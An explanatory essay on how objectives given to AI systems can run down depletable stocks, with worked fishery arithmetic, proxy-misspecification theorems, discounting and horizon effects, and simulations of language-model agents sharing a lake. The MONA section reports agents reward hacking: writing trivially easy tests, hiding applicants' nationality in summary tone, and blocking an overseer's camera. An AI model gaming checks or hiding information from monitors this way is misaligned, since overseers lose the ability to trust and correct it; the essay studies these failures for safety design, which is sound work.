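# Protecting depletable stocks in the objectives given to AI systems

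## What is a stock, and how can returns stay high while it runs down?

An AI system's output usually depends on things that its objective does not mention. A program that sets fishing quotas needs enough fish left in the sea to breed, and a controller that sells stored electricity needs a battery in good condition. These stocks can also be intangible. A recommendation service keeps its users only while they trust it, and a profession that hands its work to software may lose the skills it needs to check that software. In each case, present use can reduce the stock on which later output depends. If the system's reward counts only output, the system can score well for years while it uses up that stock. Protecting depletable stocks means designing objectives, limits and checks that prevent this. The subject combines the old economics of fisheries, forests and mines with the much newer design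 of machines that learn from reward.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that persists over time and shrinks with use; it may or may not be replenished. A flow is the amount added to or taken from a stock per unit of time. For example, the tonnes of fish in a fishery on a given day are a stock, and the tonnes caught per year are a flow. Donella Meadows, in *Thinking in Systems*, explains the relation with a bathtub. The water level rises when the tap runs faster than the drain, falls when the drain runs faster, and holds steady when the two match, even though water is still passing through the tub. A stock need not be physical; Meadows also counts a person's reserve of good will towards others as one.

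Stocks differ in whether and how fast they recover. A mineral deposit is non-renewable because it gains almost nothing on any human timescale, so the rate of mining only affects how soon it runs out. A fish population is renewable because it can replace what a fleet takes within a year or so, provided that enough fish remain. Other stocks recover slowly. Soil accumulates over centuries, and polluted groundwater clears only as fast as the water underground is replaced, which may take decades or longer. A single device can contain both a fast stock and a slow one. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates an energy reserve shared by four agents, each run by a language model. The reserve's charge refills every day, while its capacity changes more slowly and can shrink after heavy use or deep discharge.

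It also matters whether the inflow depends on the stock itself. A reservoir that runs dry can refill because rain falls however little water is left, but a fish population that dies out can't recover because new fish come only from existing ones.

Depletion is hard to notice because a stock allows outflow to exceed inflow for a time. People can pump groundwater faster than it recharges for a long while before they damage the aquifer. Meadows regards such delays as partly good, since they leave time to experiment and to revise policies that are not working. But that time is useful only to people who monitor the water table, because a farmer who looks only at the pump may see the same flow in the last good year as in the first.

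### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions bring it reward. The program is called the agent, and what it acts on is called the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) introduces the other terms using the example of setting fishing quotas. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, here the size of the fish population. The action is the quota for the year. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward.

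A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action. One example is "catch 120 tonnes, whatever happens". Another is "catch everything above 500 tonnes, and nothing if the stock is below that", and the best policy in simple fishery models has this form. The agent may not see the state exactly. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) describes an agent that acts as a fishery manager and sets a quota each year from two imperfect measurements, the total weight of the stock and the mean weight of a fish.

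The agent tries to make a sum of rewards as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ₋₁

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by it once for each step it must wait. With γ = 0.95 and steps of one year, 100 tonnes of fish thirteen years away count for as much as 51 tonnes today. With γ = 0.8, they count for less than 6. The horizon H is the number of steps in the sum, and anything that happens after it has no weight. Researchers call the sum "the return", but the returns that matter for depletion are returns in the ordinary sense, meaning the visible output for which the system earns reward, such as catch, clicks or revenue.

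The usual reward in the fishery is the catch. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes the quota problem this way. The state is the number of fish, the reward is the harvest actually taken, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected harvest over time. Fish left in the water are therefore part of the state but not the reward, and they have value to the agent only as a means to later catches. If the designers also care about the fish for other reasons, or about catches beyond the horizon, then the harvest is a proxy objective, meaning one that leaves out part of what its designers care about.

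An agent can conserve a stock even when its objective omits it. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained an agent on harvest alone in a simulated fishery, and it learned to stop fishing when the stock was low. On average it kept slightly more fish in the water than the mathematically optimal policy would have. An agent that gives enough weight to later catches, and has learned how the stock responds to fishing, can conserve fish solely to increase its total harvest. If either condition fails, it may deplete the stock.

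### A fishery with fixed numbers

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Let S be the stock of fish in tonnes at the start of a year. The stock a year later is

next stock = S + 0.4 S (1 − S/1000) − catch

The middle term is the regrowth, the weight of fish that the population adds in a year. It follows the logistic rule. The number 1000 is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the waters can support, and the bracket is the fraction of that capacity still unused. When fish are scarce, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows by nearly 40 per cent a year. As the population rises, food and space run short, and growth slows until it stops at 1000 tonnes.

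Regrowth in tonnes is therefore small when the stock is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is near capacity, because there is little room for more. It is 36 tonnes a year at a stock of either 100 or 900 tonnes. For a stock of S tonnes, regrowth is 0.4S − 0.0004S². Its slope, 0.4 − 0.0008S, is zero when S is 500, so regrowth peaks there at 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year. In general, a logistic stock with growth rate r and capacity K regrows fastest at K/2, where regrowth is rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace indefinitely.

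A catch can be called sustainable because it matches regrowth, yet leave the stock unable to recover from a small loss. A catch of 75 tonnes matches regrowth at two stock levels, 750 and 250. If the stock slips from 750 to 740, regrowth rises to 77 tonnes and the stock climbs back. If it slips from 250 to 240, regrowth drops to 73 tonnes and the stock keeps falling. As the catch rises to 100 tonnes, these two levels converge at 500. The stock then holds as long as nothing disturbs it, but after any loss, however small, a fleet that keeps taking 100 tonnes takes more than the fish can replace.

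Real populations have age groups and good and bad years. In some species, a population that becomes too sparse shrinks even without fishing, because the survivors fail to find mates. The logistic rule leaves all of this out, and it favours the fish, because the smallest populations grow fastest relative to their size. It is still the standard starting point in the economics of renewable resources. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it in simulations because it is transparent and comparable with the classic models.

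### Thirteen good years

Now suppose the agent's policy is to catch 120 tonnes a year, a fifth more than the maximum sustainable yield, starting from a stock of 500 tonnes. If the stock plus the year's regrowth is less than 120 tonnes, the agent takes whatever there is. The table shows selected years, with figures in tonnes, rounded. The last column is the catch minus the regrowth, which is the part of the catch that comes out of the stock.

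| Year | Stock at start | Regrowth | Catch | Drawn from the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 4 | 439 | 99 | 120 | 21 |
| 7 | 371 | 93 | 120 | 27 |
| 10 | 280 | 81 | 120 | 39 |
| 12 | 194 | 63 | 120 | 57 |
| 13 | 137 | 47 | 120 | 73 |
| 14 | 64 | 24 | 88 | 64 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The catch is 120 tonnes a year for thirteen years. In the fourteenth year it falls to 88 tonnes, and after that nothing is left to catch or to breed.

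Someone who sees only the catch column cannot tell that anything is wrong. The catch is the same for thirteen years, so any forecast based on it alone would put the fourteenth at 120 tonnes as well. But the source of the catch changes. In the first year five-sixths of it is new growth, and by the thirteenth well over half is breeding stock. The reward per tonne is the same for both. Over the whole period the fleet lands 1,648 tonnes, of which 1,148 are regrowth and 500 are the original stock.

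The collapse also speeds up. The regrowth curve is almost flat near its peak, so at the start of the sixth year, with more than a fifth of the stock gone, the fish still replace 96 tonnes a year. Even someone measuring regrowth would see little cause for concern at that stage. As the stock shrinks further, the curve steepens and each year's shortfall lowers the next year's regrowth. The stock loses more in the last three years than in the first eight.

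A manager who waits for the first poor catch before closing the fishery will act too late, because the 88 tonnes caught in year fourteen are the last fish. If the manager had closed it a year earlier, with 64 tonnes still in the water, the stock would have needed eight years without fishing to recover to more than 500 tonnes.

The fleet that takes 120 tonnes a year runs out of fish after 14 years, but its total catch stays ahead of the steady 100-tonne fleet's until the seventeenth year. Anyone who compared the two on a ten-year record would therefore choose the fleet that was four years from running out of fish.

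All this depends quite heavily on the assumption that the catch can stay at 120 tonnes while the fish grow scarce. In the model that Gupta and colleagues use, the catch is proportional to both fishing effort and the size of the stock, so the same effort brings in less as fish become scarce. If the running example worked this way, with a fleet that took 24 per cent of the stock each year, the first catch would again be 120 tonnes, but the second would be 115, and the fishery would eventually settle at a stock of 400 tonnes and a catch of 96. The falling catch would be a warning that the stock was shrinking, and it would also relieve the pressure on the fish.

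The warning disappears again if the fleet works harder to keep its catch up. To keep landing 120 tonnes, it must take 24 per cent of the stock in the first year, 43 per cent in the tenth and 88 per cent in the thirteenth. A short-sighted agent that is rewarded for catch and can choose its own effort has a strong incentive to do this. Real harvests can also lag behind a falling stock. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues point out that harvests of Argentine hake fell only slowly between 1986 and 2014 while the stock declined. A fixed catch is therefore a reasonable model of a harvester skilled enough to find the remaining fish, and it also fits some engineered systems where no such skill is needed. The energy reserve of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues meets every request in full until the requests exceed what it holds, then rations them. It also follows the logistic rule and starts at half its capacity,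 and in the scarcest setting the agents' combined need is 1.2 times the peak regrowth, the same ratio as in the fishery.

A simulation in Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows a similar collapse under slightly different rules. The fishery has the same growth rate of 0.4, but it starts at full capacity, random shocks disturb the stock, and the reward is profit instead of tonnage. One agent considers only the current period's profit, so it always harvests as much as the rules permit, which is one and a half times the maximum sustainable yield. Until the fish run out, it earns more than an optimal planner with full knowledge of the fishery. The stock reaches zero within about fifteen steps. After that, the agent catches only the few fish that the random shocks bring back, and earns about a sixth of the planner's profit. Over 500 steps it ends up 753 units of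 reward behind the planner. In this setting even heavy underfishing loses much less reward than collapse, since a rule that always catches half of the maximum sustainable yield ends up 447 units behind.

In the running example, designers could intervene in four ways. A hard constraint would forbid any catch that leaves the stock below a minimum level (the floor), however much reward the agent loses. A budget would limit the total catch over a number of years, with a variable to record how much of the allowance is left. A penalty would subtract an amount from the reward for every tonne by which the stock falls, though a large enough catch could still outweigh it. A monitor would track a measurement other than the catch, such as the mean weight of the fish, to judge the condition of a stock that nobody can count directly.

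## When does optimisation run a stock down?

An agent that optimises can choose catches that keep the fish, unlike the fleet with its fixed catch of 120 tonnes. It may still run the stock down through omission or impatience. With omission, the objective leaves out something the designers value, so the agent preserves that thing only as far as doing so helps it earn reward. With impatience, the agent discounts later rewards so steeply that it prefers a tonne of fish today to everything that tonne would produce if left in the water, even if it models the regrowth perfectly. Making the agent patient does not make it value what its objective omits, and completing the objective does not help much if the agent gives next year's rewards very little weight.

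### What the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a simple model of an objective that omits some of what people value. The world has L numerical attributes, and people's utility rises with each one. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents with a constraint function C that also rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C is zero or less. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give the agent a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The agent then moves the world through feasible states so that the proxy approaches its highest possible value or, if it has no upper limit, keeps growing without bound.

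Their example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. User attention and page space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward the agent only for revenue and engagement. All four attributes start at 5, and none can fall below 0.

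| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1. The higher the proxy goes, the faster utility falls. Raising the proxy from 10 to 12 lowers utility by about half a unit, but the last 0.14 lowers it by nearly two units.

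This example starts with all four attributes at 5, which is the best state the constraint allows, so every step does harm. A more realistic service would start with a random or chronological ranking, which gives plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. If diversity and well-being start at 7 and the other two attributes at 1, true utility rises from 16 to 20 before it falls to 14.1. Designers who checked the results while true utility was rising would conclude that their proxy worked.

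Theorem 1 in the paper covers any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one of them, say diversity, were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the limited resource this frees to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

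How much true utility is lost in such a final state depends on how far the attributes missing from the objective can fall. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4, the agent would push both down to 4 and true utility would end at 19.7, a loss of less than 2 per cent.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss of utility has no limit. Suppose that for every level of utility, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep pushing the world further in any direction without making it either impossible or unacceptable. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces utility to any chosen level or below, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. The proof resembles the earlier one. A compact set contains a state with the highest proxy score in the set. From there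 the agent can lower a missing attribute a little more and raise the proxy, which takes the state out of the set. An agent that keeps improving the proxy must eventually pass the highest score available inside the set, and from then on utility is below the chosen level.

The theorem's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so harm is not guaranteed when the set is not compact. Suppose that, instead of the limit on their squares, the recommender's four attributes had to add up to at most 20 and had no minimum. The agent could exchange well-being for revenue one for one forever, and the total would stay at 20. Utility falls only if the exchange gets worse, either because people value each further unit of revenue less or because each one takes more of the resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a condition of this kind is sufficient for harm when utility and the constraint are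 sums of separate terms for each attribute and the amount of resource needed for a further unit of any attribute does not shrink towards zero.

Their proxy also always increases with more of any attribute it rewards, and in their model every attribute only uses up the shared resource. A fish stock doesn't fit the second assumption, because fish left in the water reduce this year's catch but produce next year's, and the model contains no regrowth. Theorem 1 therefore describes a fishing agent in its last year better than one with many years ahead of it. It applies more directly to things that contribute nothing to the reward. In the running example, regrowth peaks at a stock of 500 tonnes. If seabirds need 800 tonnes, an agent rewarded for catch has no reason to keep the stock above 500, however patient it is.

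Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder version of the result. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, some of which the evaluation omits. It responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designers' real aims, so the omitted dimensions keep some weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never gives those dimensions more effort than the designers would choose, and gives them strictly less whenever both the agent's and the designers' allocations give every dimension some effort. For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the real aims, and the evaluation covers only one dimension, the agent puts 20 per cent of its effort into the other, while the designers would choose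 50 per cent. The omitted dimension may get no effort if the first units of effort bring no especially large gain. If the neglected effort is upkeep of a stock, the stock shrinks once upkeep falls short of wear.

The designers can also change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people supervising it. At each review, the designers choose the attributes for which utility rises most per unit of resource. In the recommender that starts with revenue and engagement at 1, those two are the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, when the designers should switch the agent off. They can do this only if they can tell when all four are equal, including the one they found too hard to measure. Listing everything at the start is no easier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund,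 Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information to specify.

### How patient the agent must be

Now suppose the designers want only catch, so the objective omits nothing. Fishing costs nothing, the agent has no annual catch limit, and it knows the regrowth curve exactly. It must decide how many fish to leave.

If it leaves one more tonne, it gives up one tonne of catch this year. Next year it can take that tonne back together with whatever extra regrowth the tonne produced, and the stock is then where it would have been anyway. The extra regrowth from one more tonne is the marginal regrowth, the slope of the regrowth curve, which is 0.4 − 0.0008S. Waiting a year therefore turns one tonne into 1 + marginal regrowth, which the agent multiplies by its discount factor. If the result is above 1 the agent leaves the tonne, and if it is below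 1 the agent catches it. The agent stops fishing at the stock where

discount factor × (1 + marginal regrowth) = 1

This is a rule that the mathematician Colin Clark worked out for fisheries in two 1973 articles, applied to the case where harvesting costs nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, marginal regrowth must be 1/0.95 − 1, or 5.3 per cent, which occurs at a stock of 434 tonnes. The table shows the result for other discount factors.

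| Yearly discount factor | Marginal regrowth needed | Stock held (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 487 | 99.9 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 434 | 98 |
| 0.90 | 11.1% | 361 | 92 |
| 0.80 | 25.0% | 188 | 61 |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 83 | 31 |
| 0.714 or less | 40.0% or more | 0 | 0 |

Each extra tonne of fish left in the water adds at most 0.4 tonnes of regrowth a year, even when few fish remain. If the discount factor is below 1/1.4, or 0.714, the agent's best policy by its own measure is therefore to take all 600 tonnes of stock and regrowth in the first year. With a factor of 0.7, for example, a steady catch of 100 tonnes a year for ever is worth only 333 tonnes today, less than the 600 tonnes available at once. With a factor of 0.95, the steady catch is worth 2,000 tonnes and the best policy is worth 2,033. That policy takes 166 tonnes in the first year, which brings the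 stock down to 434 tonnes, and about 98 tonnes a year after that.

Colin Clark showed that a rational sole owner could fish a population to the brink of extinction. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) explains this in terms of investment. It treats fish as a form of capital, which the owner keeps as long as their growth gives a return at least equal to the discount rate. Overfishing had seemed to require many competing boats, and the paper recounts that a 1962 study of Pacific halibut had concluded that a sole owner would never fish a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, whatever the owner's discount rate. Clark's articles caused a sensation, but many economists regarded his result as a curiosity with little relevance to real fisheries.

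A slow-growing stock takes longer to rebuild than the fishery, and only a much more patient agent will preserve it. If the stock can grow by at most 1 per cent a year, an agent with a yearly discount factor below 0.990 will liquidate it. A mineral deposit doesn't grow at all, so if extraction is costless, an agent with any discount factor below 1 will take everything at once.

### Discounting per step

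The table is for an agent that applies its discount factor once a year. An agent that sets a quota every day applies its factor daily, and a factor of 0.99, which looks safe in the table and is common in reinforcement learning, then leads it to run the stock down. Even at its fastest, the stock grows by only 0.4/365, or about 0.11 per cent, per day. A tonne left until tomorrow is worth 0.99 × 1.0011, or about 0.991 tonnes today, so the agent catches it. The same is true of every tonne, so the agent empties the sea as fast as it can. Its daily factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a yearly factor of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026.

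The daily agent needs a discount factor of 0.95^(1/365), or 0.99986, to be as patient as an agent with a yearly factor of 0.95. With that factor it holds about 436 tonnes, but at any factor below about 0.9989 it liquidates the stock. Daily factors that are all close to 1 can therefore lead to opposite outcomes.

The general correction is to raise the discount factor for one unit of time to the power of the step length. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies this scaling in its experiments "to prevent unfair shortsightedness" as the steps become shorter. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier work also multiplied each reward by the step length to make learning less sensitive to the choice of step. When every step has the same length, this second change scales all rewards equally and so does not affect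 the fishing rule, which means that the exponent is what protects the fish. Engineers who speed up a control loop without adjusting the discount factor make their agent discount the future more heavily per unit of time, perhaps without noticing.

### Harvest costs and diminishing returns

Fishing usually costs more as fish become scarce, and this gives even an impatient agent a reason to stop. Suppose that a tonne sells for 1 unit of money and costs 100/S to catch when S tonnes are in the water. The margin is then 1 − 100/S, and fishing below 100 tonnes loses money. A tonne left at the end of one season, when fish are thin and expensive to catch, can be caught at the start of the next, when regrowth has made them thicker and cheaper. The agent now compares

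discount factor × (1 + marginal regrowth) × margin next season, with margin now

When fishing has a cost, an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 leaves about 233 tonnes of fish, though it would fish the stock to zero if fishing were free. With a factor of 0.95, it leaves about 489 tonnes, compared with 434 if fishing were free. An agent that optimises only for the current season stops at 100 tonnes.

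Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, prove that this effect can justify conservation even when the discount rate is above the growth rate at every stock level. It can also make the outcome depend oddly on the initial stock. In one of their numerical examples, the population grows by 10 per cent a year when it is nearly extinct and faster at somewhat larger sizes. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the optimal policy never drives it extinct. At 45 per cent, extinction is optimal from small stocks but not from larger ones. At 47 per cent, it is optimal from small and large stocks but not from those in between.

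Researchers disagree about how much fishing costs protect stocks in real fisheries. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton and colleagues claimed in a 2007 *Science* article, on empirical evidence, that the most profitable stock lies above the level of maximum sustainable yield and that even high discount rates do not threaten extinction. Clark and colleagues replied, and the central question was how catch depends on effort and the size of the stock. If catch is proportional to effortᵅ × stockᵝ, extinction is never optimal when α + β is above 1. When the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. Grafton and colleagues' own estimates for one of the fisheries they studied gave a sum of exactly 1. β is low for fish that gather in dense schools, because boats can find the last school almost as easily as the first.

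Many of the stocks that software draws on probably resemble the schooling fish. In the simulated energy reserve described earlier, the last unit is no harder to draw than the first. Getting clicks with misleading headlines also doesn't obviously become harder as trust declines, at least at first. The costless rule then applies, and the agent's costs do not slow the depletion.

With diminishing returns, each extra tonne caught in a year is worth less than the one before, so the agent has reason to spread its catch over time and no longer takes 600 tonnes at once. The stock at which it would settle stays the same, because at a steady catch a tonne is worth the same this year and next, and the value per tonne cancels out of the rule. With a factor below 0.714, the agent runs the stock down more slowly but still has no reason to keep it steady at any level above zero.

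The exception is an agent whose reward stops rising once its catch reaches a certain level. Suppose that level is 80 tonnes a year. Regrowth is at least 80 tonnes at any stock between 276 and 724 tonnes. Starting from 500, the agent takes 80 tonnes every year whatever its discount factor, because it gains nothing from taking more, and the stock climbs towards 724. Below 276 tonnes, the agent can't take 80 tonnes a year indefinitely, and if it is impatient enough it fishes the stock to nothing. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found a similar dependence on the starting stock. When benefits are a nonlinear function of the harvest, an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only from small initial stocks.

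### The end of the horizon

Clark's rule assumes the future never ends. An agent with a finite horizon, such as one trained in episodes of fixed length, gains nothing from fish left after the last step, so it has a reason to use up the stock before then even if it doesn't discount the future.

An agent with a ten-year horizon, a discount factor of 1 and no limit on its yearly catch takes 100 tonnes a year for nine years, which holds the stock at 500 tonnes, and then catches all 600 tonnes in the tenth. If its boats can land only 120 tonnes a year, it has to start running the stock down sooner. It takes 120 tonnes every year, because no other policy scores as high, and 241 tonnes are left at the end. The overfishing that looked like a mistake in the first section is the correct solution to this agent's problem. With a fifty-year horizon and the same boats, the agent would hold the stock near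 500 tonnes for decades and begin the run-down about fourteen years before the end.

In a long control problem, the best path goes quickly to a good steady state, stays near it for most of the time and leaves it near the end, much as a driver on a long journey joins a motorway and leaves it close to the destination. Control theorists call the steady stretch the turnpike and the departure the leaving arc. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) works through three versions of a fish-harvest problem and traces the leaving arc to a mismatch at the final moment. In two of the versions, the mismatch is in the adjoint variable, which measures what one more unit of stock is worth to the rest of the plan. That value is positive on the turnpike, but it must be zero at the end if the problem places no value on the fish that remain.

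The solution is to add a terminal value, a reward at the last step for the stock that remains. If this equals the discounted value of the catches that the remaining fish would support, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 keeps its stock at 434 tonnes through the final year. A fixed price per tonne would not work in the costless fishery. The agent would catch nothing in the last year if the discounted price were above that of a caught tonne, and all the remaining fish if it were below. The value of an extra tonne has to fall as the stock grows, so whoever sets it needs to know the regrowth curve.

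A horizon that moves forward with the agent also helps. In receding-horizon control, the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the beginning of the plan, then replans from the new state. If the agent with the 120-tonne boats replans every year with a ten-year window, it overfishes at first, but it cuts back once the stock can no longer supply ten full catches, because a tonne spared early produces more fish within the window. The stock settles at about 402 tonnes, with a catch of 96 tonnes a year. With a five-year window, it settles at 254 tonnes, with a catch of 76 tonnes a year. With a one-year window, sparing fish never increases the catch within the window, so the stock collapses in year fourteen as before. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2018) shows, for a standard class of control problems, that planning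 over a short window can be efficient if the terminal cost closely approximates the value of what follows.

Replanning is riskier when the discount rate changes over time. For example, if the rate is high for the near future and lower after that, the best plan is to fish hard now and conserve later. A manager who restarts the calculation each year never reaches the conservation stage. Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou (2011), in *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate*, found that repeated restarts can lower the stock to the point where the optimal policy is to harvest it to extinction. They relate the result to the collapse of the Peruvian anchovy fishery in the 1970s.

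An average-reward objective has no end point and no discounting. The agent maximises its long-run reward per step, so a single catch of 600 tonnes followed by nothing has an average of zero, and the best possible average is 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500. The length of a step no longer matters either, as long as the designers convert the average to the same unit of time. But temporary changes don't affect the average. An agent that fished the stock down to one tonne and then waited about twenty years for it to grow back past 500 would have the same long-run average as one that never overfished. For a mineral deposit, the objective gives no guidance, because every way of using up a finite amount averages to zero over an endless future.

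### The case for a short horizon

Longer horizons protect a stock that future reward depends on, but they also let an agent learn long schemes that its supervisors can't follow. For this reason, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose in *MONA* training agents with the shortest possible horizon. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. For instance, an early step might weaken a check that the agent faces later. Supervisors can't penalise a scheme they don't recognise, but an agent has no incentive to set one up if it gets no credit for later rewards.

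MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

and nothing later counts, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. The approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still do things that pay off only later, but it learns to do them because the overseer expects them to pay off.

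Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so it got high measured reward while its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model got less measured reward but wrote better code. In the second setting, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them, using data in which nationality predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the MONA model did not. In the third, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two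 boxes.

The protection disappears if the approval depends on actual outcomes. In one loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task. The agent learned to pass the nationality to the frozen model, and the hack returned. This rules out valuing a fish stock by running a fixed fishing policy forward from each state and crediting the agent with the catches that follow.

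Short horizons also reduce performance. An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably when the approval signal was noisier, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released data for a neural-network agent, which hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model, the best agent still never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps,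 against about a million in the original work, so the low figure may largely reflect too little training.

Under MONA, only the overseer's approval gives an agent with a discount factor of 0 a reason to conserve a depletable stock. Without it, the agent takes all 600 tonnes in the first year. This is a single-step hack as Farquhar and colleagues define it, because one action earns the reward and does the damage, and they state that MONA does not prevent such hacks. With approval, the agent conserves the stock only as well as the overseer understands the fishery. An overseer who knows the regrowth curve and discounts later catches by a factor of 0.95 a year can make the agent keep the stock at 434 tonnes. An overseer who relies on the catch record would approve catches of 120 tonnes a year for thirteen years.

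## Do language-model agents conserve a stock they depend on?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning maximises a known sum of rewards, so its discount factor and horizon determine how many fish it leaves in the water. A language model that manages a resource usually has no such sum. Its operators describe the task in words, and the model replies with an amount to harvest. Nobody can calculate beforehand how much weight it will give to later catches, so researchers have tested models on simulated stocks. Most of these experiments have several agents share a stock, which adds another reason for depletion, because other agents may catch the fish that one agent leaves.

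### Five fishermen on a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, which they describe as the first platform for testing how language models share a common resource. In each twelve-month run, five copies of one model play fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what the others caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, but if fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the stock never recovers.

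The group does best by taking 50 tonnes a month, or 10 per agent, because the remaining 50 tonnes then double to 100. Each agent catches 120 tonnes over the year this way, compared with 20 if the group empties the lake in the first month.

These fish grow far faster than those in the running example. A tonne left in the lake becomes two tonnes a month later, so a sole owner would leave it there at any monthly discount factor above 0.5. An agent that shares the lake with four others has much less reason to wait. If all five share next month's fish equally, the agent that spared the tonne gets back only 0.4 tonnes.

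Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three mathematically equivalent scenarios: the fishery, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for twelve months in only 53 per cent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo 40 per cent. Eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison never reached twelve months, and each of those eight averaged less than two months.

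*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment, with three runs for each model from the original study, and added several newer models. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months in every run. The other nine models emptied the lake within about two months. The GPT-4o agents survived but underused the lake, catching only 71 tonnes each out of a possible 120, while the DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo agents came within a tonne of the maximum.

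Models that failed typically took more than 70 per cent of the fish in the first month, while those that survived took less than 50 per cent. Curvo and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to the agents being unable to talk until after the first harvest. But a group could still recover from a first harvest of 70 tonnes. The remaining 30 tonnes would double to 60, and if the group then took only 10, the lake would be full again a month later. The groups that collapsed had either taken nearly everything at once or failed to cut back in the second month.

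### What helped the fishermen

Piatti and colleagues compared runs with and without conversation between the agents and found that conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Most of it was negotiation. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents tended to make their resource last longer.

Adding one sentence had a much larger effect on some of the weaker models. The sentence reminded each agent that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. Piatti and colleagues call this universalisation, after the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. In the reproduction, the added sentence raised survival from one or two months to the full twelve for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both sizes of Llama 3. Mistral-7B went from one month to about seven, and the two Llama 2 models still lasted only one.

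The sentence gave the agents both a moral prompt and the sustainable limit as a number, so they no longer had to work out the limit. Piatti and colleagues suggest that most models failed because they could not foresee the long-term effects of their catches, and a model with that weakness would benefit from the number alone. The experiment does not show whether the moral prompt, the number, or both made the difference.

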